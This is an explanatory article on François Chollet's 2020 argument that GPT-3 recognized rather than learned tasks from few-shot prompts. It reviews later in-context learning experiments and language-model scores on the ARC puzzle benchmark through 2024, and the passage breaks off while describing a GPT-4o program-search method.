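# Chollet's 2020 argument that GPT-3's few-shot learning would not generalize

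## What Chollet claimed about GPT-3 in 2020

In 2020 François Chollet, a Google researcher and the creator of the Keras library for building neural networks, argued that the language model GPT-3 probably did not learn new tasks from the examples in its prompt. He thought the model more likely matched each prompt to a task already present in its training text. He expected bigger models of the same kind to write more convincingly but still fail on anything truly new. OpenAI, which built GPT-3, had said the model's main novelty was its ability to pick up a task from a few examples, and Chollet doubted that anyone had yet shown this ability. Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a new task. In 2019 Chollet had published a definition of intelligence and a test that are relevant to that question.

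### GPT-3 and few-shot prompting

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) announced OpenAI's GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. That was about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Developers at the time usually adapted a model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of labelled examples. The paper instead used few-shot prompting, which gives the model examples without changing its weights. Each prompt contained some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by one unfinished case for GPT-3 to complete.

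One prompt in the GPT-3 paper has the model supply the missing last word of a passage. A solved example says that Alice and Bob are friends, then gives the sentence and its answer: "Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob". The final passage, left unanswered, says that George bought some baseball equipment, a ball, a glove and a ____. GPT-3 found the right word for 86.4 percent of passages when it had several examples, 76.2 percent when it had none, and 72.5 percent when it had one.

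Brown and colleagues explain that the examples helped by showing the format of the answer. A passage can reasonably continue in many ways, and the examples make clear that the answer is exactly one word long. GPT-3 could evidently finish sentences already, so the examples showed it which of its abilities to use rather than teaching it a new one. The paper calls this use of the prompt in-context learning, and a footnote leaves open whether the model learns the task on the spot or recognizes a pattern from training.

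Task learning means using the examples in the prompt to work out a rule the model did not learn in training, while task recognition means using them to identify a task it did learn in training. A high score on a familiar kind of task could come from either.

### Skill, intelligence and ARC

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguished intelligence from skill, which is how well a system performs a given task. A developer can raise a system's skill by writing knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying more training data. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs Chollet's tests, says that developers can "buy" skill in this way, and that doing so hides how well the system itself generalizes. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

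He gave the definition a mathematical form. Leaving out some of the averaging, each task contributes roughly

value of the skill gained × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over a stated range of tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge built in at the start, and experience is the relevant information the system receives while learning. Generalization difficulty compares two programs, the shortest one that handles the training situations and the shortest one that handles the test situations. It is the share of the second that the first does not already supply. If the training solution works unchanged on the test, the difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the measure however high the score.

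This definition counts against a model like GPT-3. Its training text makes the experience term very large, and the difficulty term approaches zero for any task that text already contains. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker doubts that all of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. The argument about GPT-3 requires only this weaker claim.

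Chollet also ranked systems by how much novelty they can handle. Local generalization covers new cases of a known task, provided that training sampled the task densely. For example, a classifier trained on many photographs of cats can label another one. Broad generalization covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. A car would need it to drive anywhere a person can. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered, and people are the usual example. Chollet placed deep learning at the local end, and loosely compared a deep learning model to a lookup table that returns the stored answer for similar inputs. He usually calls this interpolation, meaning that the model answers a new case by blending known cases close to it in its learned representation.

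The paper ended with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1), a test made up of puzzles on coloured grids. TechTalks' *Artificial intelligence* (2019) introduced it with three solved problems and a fourth for readers to solve. The solver has to produce the whole output grid with every cell correct. Chollet kept the required knowledge close to what people may have from birth, such as a sense of objects, counting and simple geometry, so that schooling or a large training set should give little advantage.

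A puzzle in this format might have input grids with single blue squares and some larger rectangles. In the outputs, blue lines join the single squares, and certain rectangles have turned blue. A solver comparing inputs with outputs will probably notice the lines first. The rectangles take more thought because only some of them changed colour. A guess such as "large rectangles turn blue" has to fit every solved pair. The rule that does fit is that a rectangle turns blue if one of the new lines crosses it. The solver then joins the blue squares in the test grid, recolours any rectangles the lines cross, and leaves the rest unchanged.

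An ARC task is structured like a few-shot prompt, with some worked examples followed by a case to finish. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of performance on ARC, explains that under Chollet's definition the demonstrations are the experience and the rule inferred from them is the skill. But Chollet meant each puzzle to need a rule the solver had not practised, so looking up a known task would not help as it could with a translation or fill-in-the-blank prompt.

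### The five claims

Chollet discussed GPT-3 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet* episode of 30 August 2020. His remarks were unscripted, and he cited no experiment on GPT-3 in that part of the conversation. He made five claims, covering both the model as it stood and what he expected of its successors.

1. GPT-3 was recognizing tasks and not learning them. Chollet called this "very likely", given how much text the model had trained on: it was "just recognizing the task instead of just developing a model of the task". He also hedged. If GPT-3 really could learn a task from a few examples, that was novel, very interesting and worth investigating. He was "not entirely convinced" that anyone had shown it.

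2. Its apparent reasoning would break down in a novel situation. The reasoning visible in GPT-3's output reproduced patterns from its training text, he said, and training on the entire web can produce an "illusion of reasoning" in many different situations. Even a model trained on everything humanity had ever recorded would face a future that differed from the record. He imagined a GPT-3 trained on data from 2002 and used in 2020, which would lack common facts and even vocabulary. The illustration is weaker than the claim. A person who had slept through those eighteen years would lack the same facts, and a user can put missing facts into a prompt. The harder matter is whether the model can work with something unfamiliar once it has it.

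3. More layers and more training data would make the text more plausible without curing the flaw. Plausibility was the only constraint on what GPT-3 wrote, in Chollet's account. Nothing held it to the facts or to consistency, so a questioner could draw out two contradictory answers by wording one question in two ways. The host, Lex Fridman, asked whether a GPT with 100 trillion parameters, a figure suggested by the number of synapses in a human brain, might be different in nature. Chollet did not think so.

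4. Training data was the bottleneck, and it could not grow another hundredfold. Chollet was not worried about computing time or model size. But OpenAI was already training on "basically the entire web", and a company such as Google could add only incrementally to that. He guessed, while saying he did not have the number, that GPT-3 had used at least a hundred times as much data as its predecessor GPT-2.

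5. GPT-3 could write programs like those it had seen, and could not solve unseen programming problems. The reason he gave was that interpolation does not work in the space of programs. A blend of two plausible sentences is often a plausible sentence. A blend of two working programs is usually broken, and changing a single character can make a correct program wrong.

The first claim relies on the size of GPT-3's training set, which makes it possible that the model had seen a given task before but does not show that it had, or that it relied on memory to do the task. The claim also risks being impossible to refute, because nobody can read hundreds of billions of words, and a sceptic can explain any success by supposing that the training set contained something similar. Testing the first two claims requires tasks that are known to be new before the model is tested on them. Brown and colleagues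 had begun to do this with a few tasks they invented.

The figures behind Chollet's data claim were less certain than his tone suggested. GPT-2 trained on about 40 gigabytes of text. Brown and colleagues report that the main part of GPT-3's data, a filtered crawl of the web, came to 570 gigabytes, which is closer to fifteen times as much than to a hundred. They had cut that crawl down from 45 terabytes, and training used less than half of what remained, so OpenAI had not yet used up the text it held, let alone the web. Chollet himself pointed to a way to keep making progress despite a shortage of raw data, which is to improve the data. When he worked with a Google image classifier trained on 350 million automatically labelled pictures, adding more of the noisy data soon brought diminishing returns, while a smaller set labelled by hand gave a better model and took less time to train on.

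The claims about data and scale are also separate predictions. If data had stopped growing, larger models might have disappointed for that reason alone, leaving it unclear whether scale could fix the flaw. Chollet expected the flaw to remain even if data kept growing. The programming claim is the narrowest of the five and the easiest to check, because tests of a program give a pass-or-fail result.

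### Programs over learned knowledge

Chollet still thought language models could be useful. He thought a significant part of intelligence might well be a giant associative memory, which returns whatever resembles the query, but that this was only a part. He also thought training much like GPT-3's was a better way to make the web's knowledge available to machines than the semantic web, an older project that relied on people to structure the information by hand.

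Chollet proposed supplying the missing part with explicit reasoning programs that developers would write. A model like GPT-3 would provide concepts and common sense, held in its latent space, the internal representation in which related things lie close together. The programs would operate over that space and enforce rules that plausible text can break. He argued for this partly on practical grounds, because GPT-3 was hard to steer and anyone building a product on it would have to constrain it.

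He reasoned the same way about self-driving cars. He recalled a Google paper in which some 30 million road situations had not been enough to train a driving model, whereas a person, with a lifetime of other knowledge, needs 20 or 30 hours of practice. He advised using deep learning for perception and giving the car an explicit model of its surroundings. Strong generalization in the AI systems of 2020, he said, tended to come from abstractions that human engineers had written as programs. His proposal left most of the abstraction to people. It included no account of how a machine would write the reasoning program for a problem its engineers had not foreseen, an ability that Chollet's own definition of intelligence requires.

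### The scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern took the opposite view of GPT-3 in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in response to the model's release. The strong form of this hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to cope with all the data, without the need for a separate reasoning program.

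Gwern's reason is that once a model has learned the easy regularities in text, it can predict better only by learning causal and commonsense reasoning. One can measure a model's error in bits per character, the average amount of information it still lacks about the next letter. Guessing bytes at random gives an error of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers it to about 5, and learning words and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. After that the gains become tiny. For example, a model that always matches "she" to a woman's name improves its average by less than 0.02 bits over one that guesses the pronoun at random. People reach about 0.7 bits. Gwern writes that "the last bits are deepest" because getting down to that level means handling the hard cases, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts or freezes, whether a character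 who died ten sentences ago is still dead, and what a schemer at a dinner party wants.

According to Gwern, a network memorizes early in training because a table of remembered sums is simpler than a procedure for addition. But the web contains far too many sums to store, so at some point the most compact way to predict them all is to do arithmetic. Gwern applied the same reasoning to few-shot prompting, arguing that a text collection full of slightly different tasks is too varied for a model to learn each one separately, so it tends to learn a general method for picking up tasks. This directly opposes Chollet's first claim, because Gwern thought the size and variety of the training set lead a model to learn, while Chollet took its size as a reason to suspect recognition.

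Gwern acknowledged that the argument shows a model with a low enough error would have to reason, but not that training would ever reach that error. Reaching it might take more text than exists, which is close to Chollet's point about data. Or a model might use its whole capacity on surface detail and facts, since the hard cases add so little to the average error. Gwern's view changed because GPT-3's error had kept falling on the predicted curve and few-shot ability had appeared without anyone designing for it. In the essay's question-and-answer passage, Gwern answered "I don't know" to the question of what a still larger model would learn.

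The few-shot evidence is the weak point in this case. Gwern treated GPT-3's few-shot results as a demonstration that the model had learned how to learn, which is the inference Chollet questioned. Gwern did think the standard benchmarks measured GPT-3's abilities poorly and suggested that something like ARC might work better, but GPT-3 scored zero on ARC.

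## Does few-shot prompting recognize a task or learn it?

Experiments since 2020 suggest that language models both recognize tasks and learn them from few-shot prompts. Small models mostly use the examples in a prompt to identify a task they already know, as Chollet suspected of GPT-3. Larger models, and in some tests the original GPT-3, can also learn a rule that was almost certainly not in their training data. But the rules in these tests were simple and usually close to something familiar, so a narrower version of Chollet's doubt about truly new tasks still stands.

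### OpenAI's own tests

Brown and colleagues looked for tasks that the web was unlikely to contain. For one, they defined a made-up word and asked GPT-3 to use it in a sentence. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, the model wrote, in part, "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". All five sentences OpenAI published are plausible. But only the words were new, since dictionaries and schoolbooks are full of definitions followed by example sentences.

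Unscrambling words was a better test because GPT-3's score depended on the examples. In the easiest version, it had to remove stray characters inserted between a word's letters. It recovered about 67 percent of words after 100 examples, 45 percent after one and 8 percent after none. It solved 38.6 percent of words with rotated letters and almost never reversed a word correctly. Brown and colleagues concluded that the model appeared to learn these tasks from the prompt, though they could not be certain that the tasks were absent from the training text.

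OpenAI's researchers checked whether GPT-3 had memorized answers to arithmetic problems. It got 80.2 percent of three-digit additions and 94.2 percent of three-digit subtractions right. They searched the training data for 2,000 test problems of each kind and found only 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions. The model's mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a 1, also looked like failed calculation. This rules out a stored table of sums, but it does not show that addition was a new task for GPT-3. Chollet claimed that GPT-3 recognized *tasks*, and a model can recognize addition and then work out a sum it has never seen.

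Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned its tasks or recognized them, and expected the answer to vary by task. Translation clearly came from training, while unscrambling words and tasks with nonsense words seemed most likely to involve real learning. They added that it is also unclear what people learn from scratch.

### The case for recognition

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned recognition into a mathematical theory. They supposed that every training document follows a hidden "concept". A short biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model has to infer the concept in order to continue the document. A prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" sets off the same inference, and the probability of each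 possible answer is

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The first factor is the probability of an output, such as "Polish", if a given concept is the right one. The second is the probability of that concept given the prompt. The integral adds up the products of the two factors over every concept the model has already learned, so more probable concepts count for more. The examples affect the output mainly through the second factor. If a rival concept makes each example half as likely as the true concept does, ten examples cut the rival's relative weight about a thousandfold. The true concept then almost entirely determines the answer, and the model has not acquired a new rule.

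The proof assumes that the concept behind the prompt was in the model's training data, so it cannot show that models are incapable of learning new concepts from a prompt. Xie and colleagues tested this separately by training a small model on artificial text built from five concepts and prompting it with five others, and in-context learning failed. This is a clear example of recognition without learning, but training on only five concepts does very little to favor a general method.

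In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models prompts with 16 labelled examples, such as reviews marked positive or negative, but replaced the correct labels with random ones. A model that learns the task from the pairs should score much worse with random labels. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, in models from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points. The models apparently used the examples to identify the kind of text and the kind of answer involved.

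Min and colleagues wrote that, on a strict definition of learning, language models "do not learn new tasks at test time". Their study is probably the best evidence for Chollet's first claim, but they could afford to test GPT-3 on only 6 of their 26 datasets, and all 26 came from established benchmarks. A model that can already tell a good review from a bad one doesn't need the labels, so ignoring them there is little evidence of what it would do with an unfamiliar task.

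### Fitting unseen functions

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of unknown training data by generating all of it themselves. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, only on sequences of numbers. Each sequence came from a linear function, which multiplies each of 20 input numbers by its own hidden weight and adds up the results. The prompt showed inputs with their outputs, and the network had to predict the output for one more input.

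Retrieving a remembered function cannot explain the network's accuracy. After 40 examples of a function that was not in its training data, its error was 0.0006, whereas the closest of the 32 million functions used in training would have left an error of around 0.2. A network trained on just 10,000 functions did about as well, although the closest of those would have left an error of about 0.5.

So a transformer with fixed weights can carry out a learning procedure on the contents of its prompt. But Garg and colleagues trained theirs to do that, while GPT-3 was trained only to predict web text.

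### Flipped labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested the two explanations against each other by reversing every label in the prompt. For example, a prompt might label a gripping film "negative" and a tedious one "positive", then ask for the label of the review "a delight from start to finish".

If the model only recognizes the task as sentiment analysis, it will answer "positive", as it would with ordinary labels, but if it learns the rule in the prompt, it will answer "negative". Wei and colleagues scored the answers against the *true* labels, so a model that only recognizes the task keeps its high score, while one that learns the rule scores much lower. A model that scores 90 percent with ordinary labels should fall to 10 percent if it reverses every answer. A score near 50 percent means that the examples have disrupted the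 model's usual answers without teaching it the new rule.

When the example labels were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a later model than GPT-3, fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5 percent, so it followed the reversed rule most of the time. Google's largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, fell to 31 percent. The original GPT-3 fell only to about chance. If it had only been recognizing the task, the flipped labels would not have lowered its accuracy, but it did not adopt the new rule either. Instruction tuning weakened the effect, and the instruction-tuned versions of PaLM never dropped below chance. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, so earlier associations still had some influence on their predictions.

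Even if a model completely reversed its answers to match flipped labels, it could still be recognizing a task. "Judge the sentiment, then say the opposite" combines two things that any large model has encountered, so it may count as a known concept. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that adapting to flipped labels is expected from Bayesian learning, but researchers dispute whether language models are Bayesian learners at all. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites one study that found them consistent with Bayesian learning and another that found they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information.

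### Separating the two abilities

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) measured recognition and learning separately on 16 classification datasets. The researchers isolated recognition by using random labels, which show the kind of task but not how inputs map to labels. To isolate learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for every prompt. "Positive" might be 0 in one prompt and 1 in the next, so the model could work out what each label meant only from the examples.

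With random labels, model size and the number of examples made almost no difference. The smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples, and the larger versions did little better. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, while large ones improved steadily with more examples. After 16 examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did as well as it did with the proper labels.

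That result came from the original GPT-3, without instruction training, and it counts against the strong reading of Chollet's first claim. It also fits GPT-3's failure on flipped labels, since giving a category a new name is easier than giving it its opposite's name. But the categories were not new to GPT-3, which could already sort reviews by sentiment. It gained much less on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues conceded that a model might be mapping the patterns in the prompt back to concepts from training, which they said could be considered an advanced form of recognition.

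Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked what pushes a model from one ability to the other. They returned to linear functions, now with eight weights and some random noise, and varied how many different functions the network met in training. They compared it with two ideal predictors. A perfect recognizer knows only the training functions and answers with a weighted average of them, where

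weight of a function ∝ exp(−its total squared error on the examples ÷ 2σ²)

and σ² is the amount of noise. A function that fits the examples badly loses its influence very quickly. A perfect learner uses ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits a line to the examples and allows for any weights at all.

Up to about 64 training functions, the network behaved like the recognizer and did badly on new functions. With more functions, it behaved more like the learner. Further training on the same functions made it more of a recognizer below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), and more of a learner above it, even though recognition would have given a lower error on the training tasks.

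This is a small-scale example of Gwern's argument that, with enough variety in its training data, a model will favor a general method over a list of known tasks. Too little variety may also explain why the model that Xie and colleagues trained on five concepts could not handle a sixth. Scale alone did not help here, since a network with more layers needed *more* variety to cross the threshold. It is hard to tell which side of such a threshold GPT-3 was on, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a crawl of the web. Since every function in the experiment was linear, Chollet could fairly call the result local generalization, with "fit a line" as the known task and each function as a new case of it.

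### The quarrel over interpolation

Chollet explained recognition by saying that deep learning interpolates, which started a separate argument over what "interpolates" means. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the geometrical definition, in which a new point is an interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training points and an extrapolation if it lies outside. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the area within a rubber band stretched around the points.

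In high dimensions, nearly every new point falls outside the convex hull of the training data. If points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, it takes on the order of 2^(d/2)/d training points before a new one is likely to land inside the hull. At 100 dimensions that is about ten trillion points, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that successful models extrapolate all the time, and that whether new points fall inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will generalize.

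Chollet replies that he means interpolation on a learned manifold, a curved surface where the meaningful data lie within a larger space. Alex's Notes, a reader's notes on deep learning, use handwritten digits to show how this differs from plain averaging. The average of two digits is usually a smudge, but a path along the manifold from one to the other passes only through valid digits.

Balestriero and colleagues expected a defence like this and also examined the learned representation of a trained image classifier. When they kept 10 of its 512 dimensions, 90 percent of ImageNet test images fell within the hull. When they kept 30, only 1 percent did. They found the same pattern with artificial data on a curved line. This is good evidence against the claim that learned representations bring back interpolation in the geometrical sense, but it does not refute Chollet's version, because a hull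 consists of straight-line mixtures, and a point can lie between two others along a curve while falling outside their hull.

No experiment can refute Chollet's version as it stands, because no one can observe a language model's manifold independently of its answers. A defender can say that every success lies on the manifold and every failure lies off it. The claim becomes testable once someone specifies in advance what the known cases are and how the model blends them. Raventós and colleagues did this, in effect, since their recognizer is a literal blend of known tasks, and above the threshold the network outperformed it on new tasks. A looser form of the claim also predicts that accuracy will fall as a task moves away from its common form, even if the reasoning it requires stays the same.

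### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested that prediction by changing one assumption in each of 11 familiar tasks. They asked GPT-4 and three other models to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and 8 + 1 makes 10. Carrying works as it does in ordinary addition.

When told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2 percent right in base 10 and 38.6 percent in base 9. It could name the next number in base 9 in 90 percent of cases, so it mostly understood the instruction. Accuracy depended more on how common a base was than on how close it was to 10. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Similarly, in chess, GPT-4 could tell legal openings from illegal ones 87.8 percent of the time, but this fell to 53.6 percent, close to guessing, when the knights and bishops swapped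 starting positions.

Wu and colleagues then added worked examples of the sums to the prompt.

| Base | GPT-4 accuracy, no examples | GPT-4 accuracy, 16 worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Wu and colleagues stressed the remaining gap between base 9 and base 10, which does suggest that part of GPT-4's skill at addition was specific to base 10. But sixteen examples more than doubled its base-9 score, and that improvement seems at least as important to the question of few-shot prompting. GPT-4 may have learned a procedure from the examples, or they may have helped it retrieve one it had rarely used. Base-9 arithmetic does appear on the web, and Wu and colleagues did not intend their variants to be entirely unseen. They described reasoning and recitation as two ends of a continuum,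 and noted that models that did well on the ordinary tasks generally did well on the altered ones too.

### Work since 2024

Later researchers have mostly assumed that models can both recognize and learn tasks, and have studied how the two abilities interact. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context performance. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, examined models' internal representations as they read a prompt. The general category of the task was detectable throughout. A fuller representation, which could make another copy of the model perform the task without the whole prompt, appeared only at certain points in the text. Models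 seem to assemble part of what they need while reading the prompt, though this doesn't show whether they assemble it from components learned in training.

Recognition still accounts for many apparent successes. *AudioICL-Bench* (2026) applies the same distinction to audio models and finds that earlier reports of in-context learning in these models are largely consistent with recognition. The models had already been trained extensively on the tasks in those reports, such as transcribing speech or identifying a language.

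*CL-bench* (2026) goes further than the old label experiments, with 1,899 tasks that require knowledge a model has to take from the material supplied with them. Its designers tried to keep that material out of any training set. In February 2026 the best model they tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent of the tasks. The tasks are long and demanding, with an average of nearly 17 grading criteria each, so a model could fail for many reasons besides an inability to learn. The successes are easier to interpret, because if the material was as new as the designers intended, GPT-5.1 could not have solved those tasks by recognition alone.

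## Larger models and ARC, 2020 to 2024

Language models grew much larger between 2020 and 2024, but those that answered ARC puzzles directly still failed most of them. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024, roughly what Chollet's claims about novelty and scale predicted. But these scores understate what the models could do. Some failures came from how researchers wrote the grids as text, and GPT-4o solved about half of one sample of puzzles when it wrote thousands of programs for each and a computer checked them. Chollet's claim about data was less accurate, because the largest published training sets are now more than a hundred times the size of GPT-3's.

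### Scores from direct prompting

In December 2024 Chollet said that scores on ARC had taken four years to rise from 0 percent with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o, a remark Simon Willison reprinted on his blog. The two scores are for different sets of tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports GPT-3's score on the public evaluation set, 400 tasks that anyone can download. GPT-4o's score is for the semi-private set, 100 unpublished tasks that ARC Prize shows to commercial models during testing. The newer models all received the same prompt and had one attempt at each task.

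| Model | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | no score | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% |

On the public set, scores rose from 0 percent for GPT-3 to 9 percent for GPT-4o. The semi-private score is a better guide to performance on new puzzles, because the public tasks are on GitHub, where AI companies collect training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of the same generation as GPT-4o, scored nearly three times as high, so Chollet's summary makes progress look slower than it was. Both models scored far below people. Two people who tried ARC's fully private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent.

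Chollet has estimated that models grew about 10,000-fold in scale over these years. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this for GPT-4o, because the company has not published the model's size. If he is roughly right, that growth raised the share of ARC puzzles solved by five percentage points.

For a cleaner test of scale, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, compared four versions of Meta's LLaMA that differ in little except size, using the puzzles short enough to fit in a prompt. On the first attempt, the version with 7 billion parameters solved 7 of the 400 public training tasks and none of the 400 evaluation tasks, which are harder. The version with 65 billion parameters solved 18 training tasks and 5 evaluation tasks, and GPT-4 solved 59 and 15. Size clearly helped, but even GPT-4 solved fewer than 4 percent of the evaluation tasks.

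### Grids written as text

A person sees an ARC grid as a picture, but the language models in these tests received it as a string of numbers or colour names, one row after another. Two cells that touch vertically could therefore be thirty symbols apart.

The spacing between digits also matters, because language models read text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Some models treat "86" as a single token, which makes a rule that swaps 8s and 6s very hard to find. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, suggest that this is why many language models had scored close to zero on ARC. They made each cell its own token and tested several models on all 800 public tasks. An early instruction-trained version of GPT-3, text-davinci-001, solved 11, its successor text-davinci-003 solved 85, and GPT-4 solved 77.

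Mirchandani and colleagues also replaced the digits with random tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a grid might consist of fragments such as "falls" and "Chev". The successor model still solved 44 tasks on average. Its training data is unlikely to have included ARC solutions written that way, so the model probably inferred at least some of the rules from the examples.

In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how format affected GPT-4's score on 50 easy tasks. With a plain few-shot prompt, GPT-4 solved between 5 and 12 of them, depending only on how the researchers wrote the cells. Adding worked reasoning raised the best score to 13. They also rotated some puzzles by 90 degrees. The rule stayed the same, but objects that had run along a line of text now ran down the page, and GPT-4 did much worse. GPT-4 solved 23 of the 50 tasks when a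 separate program identified the objects and listed them for it.

Chollet rejects the idea that format is the main problem. ARC grids are small and use only ten symbols, and he says a language model fine-tuned on some of the tasks easily handles small variations of them. This shows that a model can learn to read the grids, but not that GPT-4 could already read them well. The rotation test is good evidence that it could not. However, GPT-4 still failed more than half of the easy puzzles after another program had found the objects for it, and format cannot easily explain those failures.

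### ConceptARC

A model can sometimes solve a puzzle without understanding the idea behind it, for example by copying the input when the correct answer happens to be a copy. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, therefore wrote ten new tasks for each of 16 concepts, with three test grids per task. In one task on sameness, the solver must keep only the shapes that match. In another it must keep lines that point the same way, and in a third it must decide whether two halves of a grid are identical. A solver that understands sameness should solve most of the sameness tasks.

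The researchers made the tasks easier than Chollet's. The 415 people in the study averaged above 90 percent on 11 of the concepts and above 80 percent on the rest. GPT-4 scored below 30 percent on all but one concept, and 3 percent on extracting objects. The human average is slightly inflated because the researchers excluded 67 participants who failed very simple tasks or gave empty or nonsensical explanations, but that can't account for a gap of this size.

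*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) added instructions and a solved example to the first prompt, which was very bare. This raised GPT-4's overall score from 19 to 33 percent, against 91 percent for people. The paper also tested GPT-4V, which accepts images, on the 48 simplest tasks. GPT-4V solved at most 25 percent of them, while GPT-4 solved 69 percent when they were given as text. GPT-4V often failed to transcribe the grids correctly, so its score is mostly evidence of poor vision.

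Chollet's second claim, that apparent reasoning breaks down in novel situations, would predict GPT-4's uneven results across variations of one idea. But a low ConceptARC score is only a rough sign of poor understanding. The program that won the first ARC contest in 2020 scored 52 percent on ConceptARC, well above GPT-4, by trying combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations. Its author did not think it brought general intelligence any closer.

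### Chollet's restatement in June 2024

On 11 June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, an annual contest with more than a million dollars in prizes. They discussed it with Dwarkesh Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024). Chollet was more certain than he had been in 2020. He called language models a "big interpolative memory" of small programs, which they fetch and reapply, and said that GPT-4 had more skills than earlier models but "the same degree of generalization". For example, he said that models could decode a Caesar cipher (which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places) with a common shift such as three or five, but not with a shift of nine.

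Chollet also conceded more than he had in 2020. He agreed that language models generalize to some degree because their limited number of parameters forces them to compress what they learn, which is close to Gwern's argument for scaling. He said that people rely heavily on memory too. But he thought these models could generalize only locally, and that broader generalization required searching for new programs.

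Patel objected that Google's Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers from a grammar book and dictionary in its prompt. Chollet assumed the model had found the template it needed in its vast training data. His argument from ARC is better because it makes a testable prediction. Each ARC solution is a short, simple Python program, so a model that could put together new programs, "however simple", should be able to solve ARC.

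Patel asked whether the biggest language model in a year's time might reach 80 percent. Chollet was "pretty skeptical", though he did not rule it out. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 passed that mark six months later. Chollet had already cautioned that a model trained on millions or billions of similar puzzles might score well because its training overlapped with the test. He would be impressed by 80 percent from a model whose training had not tried to anticipate the test. The condition is reasonable, but he didn't say how much training on similar puzzles would be too much, and nearly every high score since has involved some.

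### Thousands of programs per puzzle

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had started working on ARC a few days before Patel recorded the interview. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes the method, which uses an unmodified GPT-4o:

1. The prompt presents the puzzle as images and as several kinds of text, including lists of the connected shapes and of the cells that change colour. It also contains worked examples of careful reasoning about other puzzles.
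2. GPT-4o reasons about the rule and writes a Python program to carry it out. It does this about 5,000 times per puzzle.
3. A computer runs every program on the puzzle's solved examples, of which there are usually three.
4. GPT-4o sees what the 12 most promising failures produced and tries to correct them, which adds about 3,000 more programs.
5. The programs that reproduce all the examples are run on the test grid, and the three most common answers become the submission.

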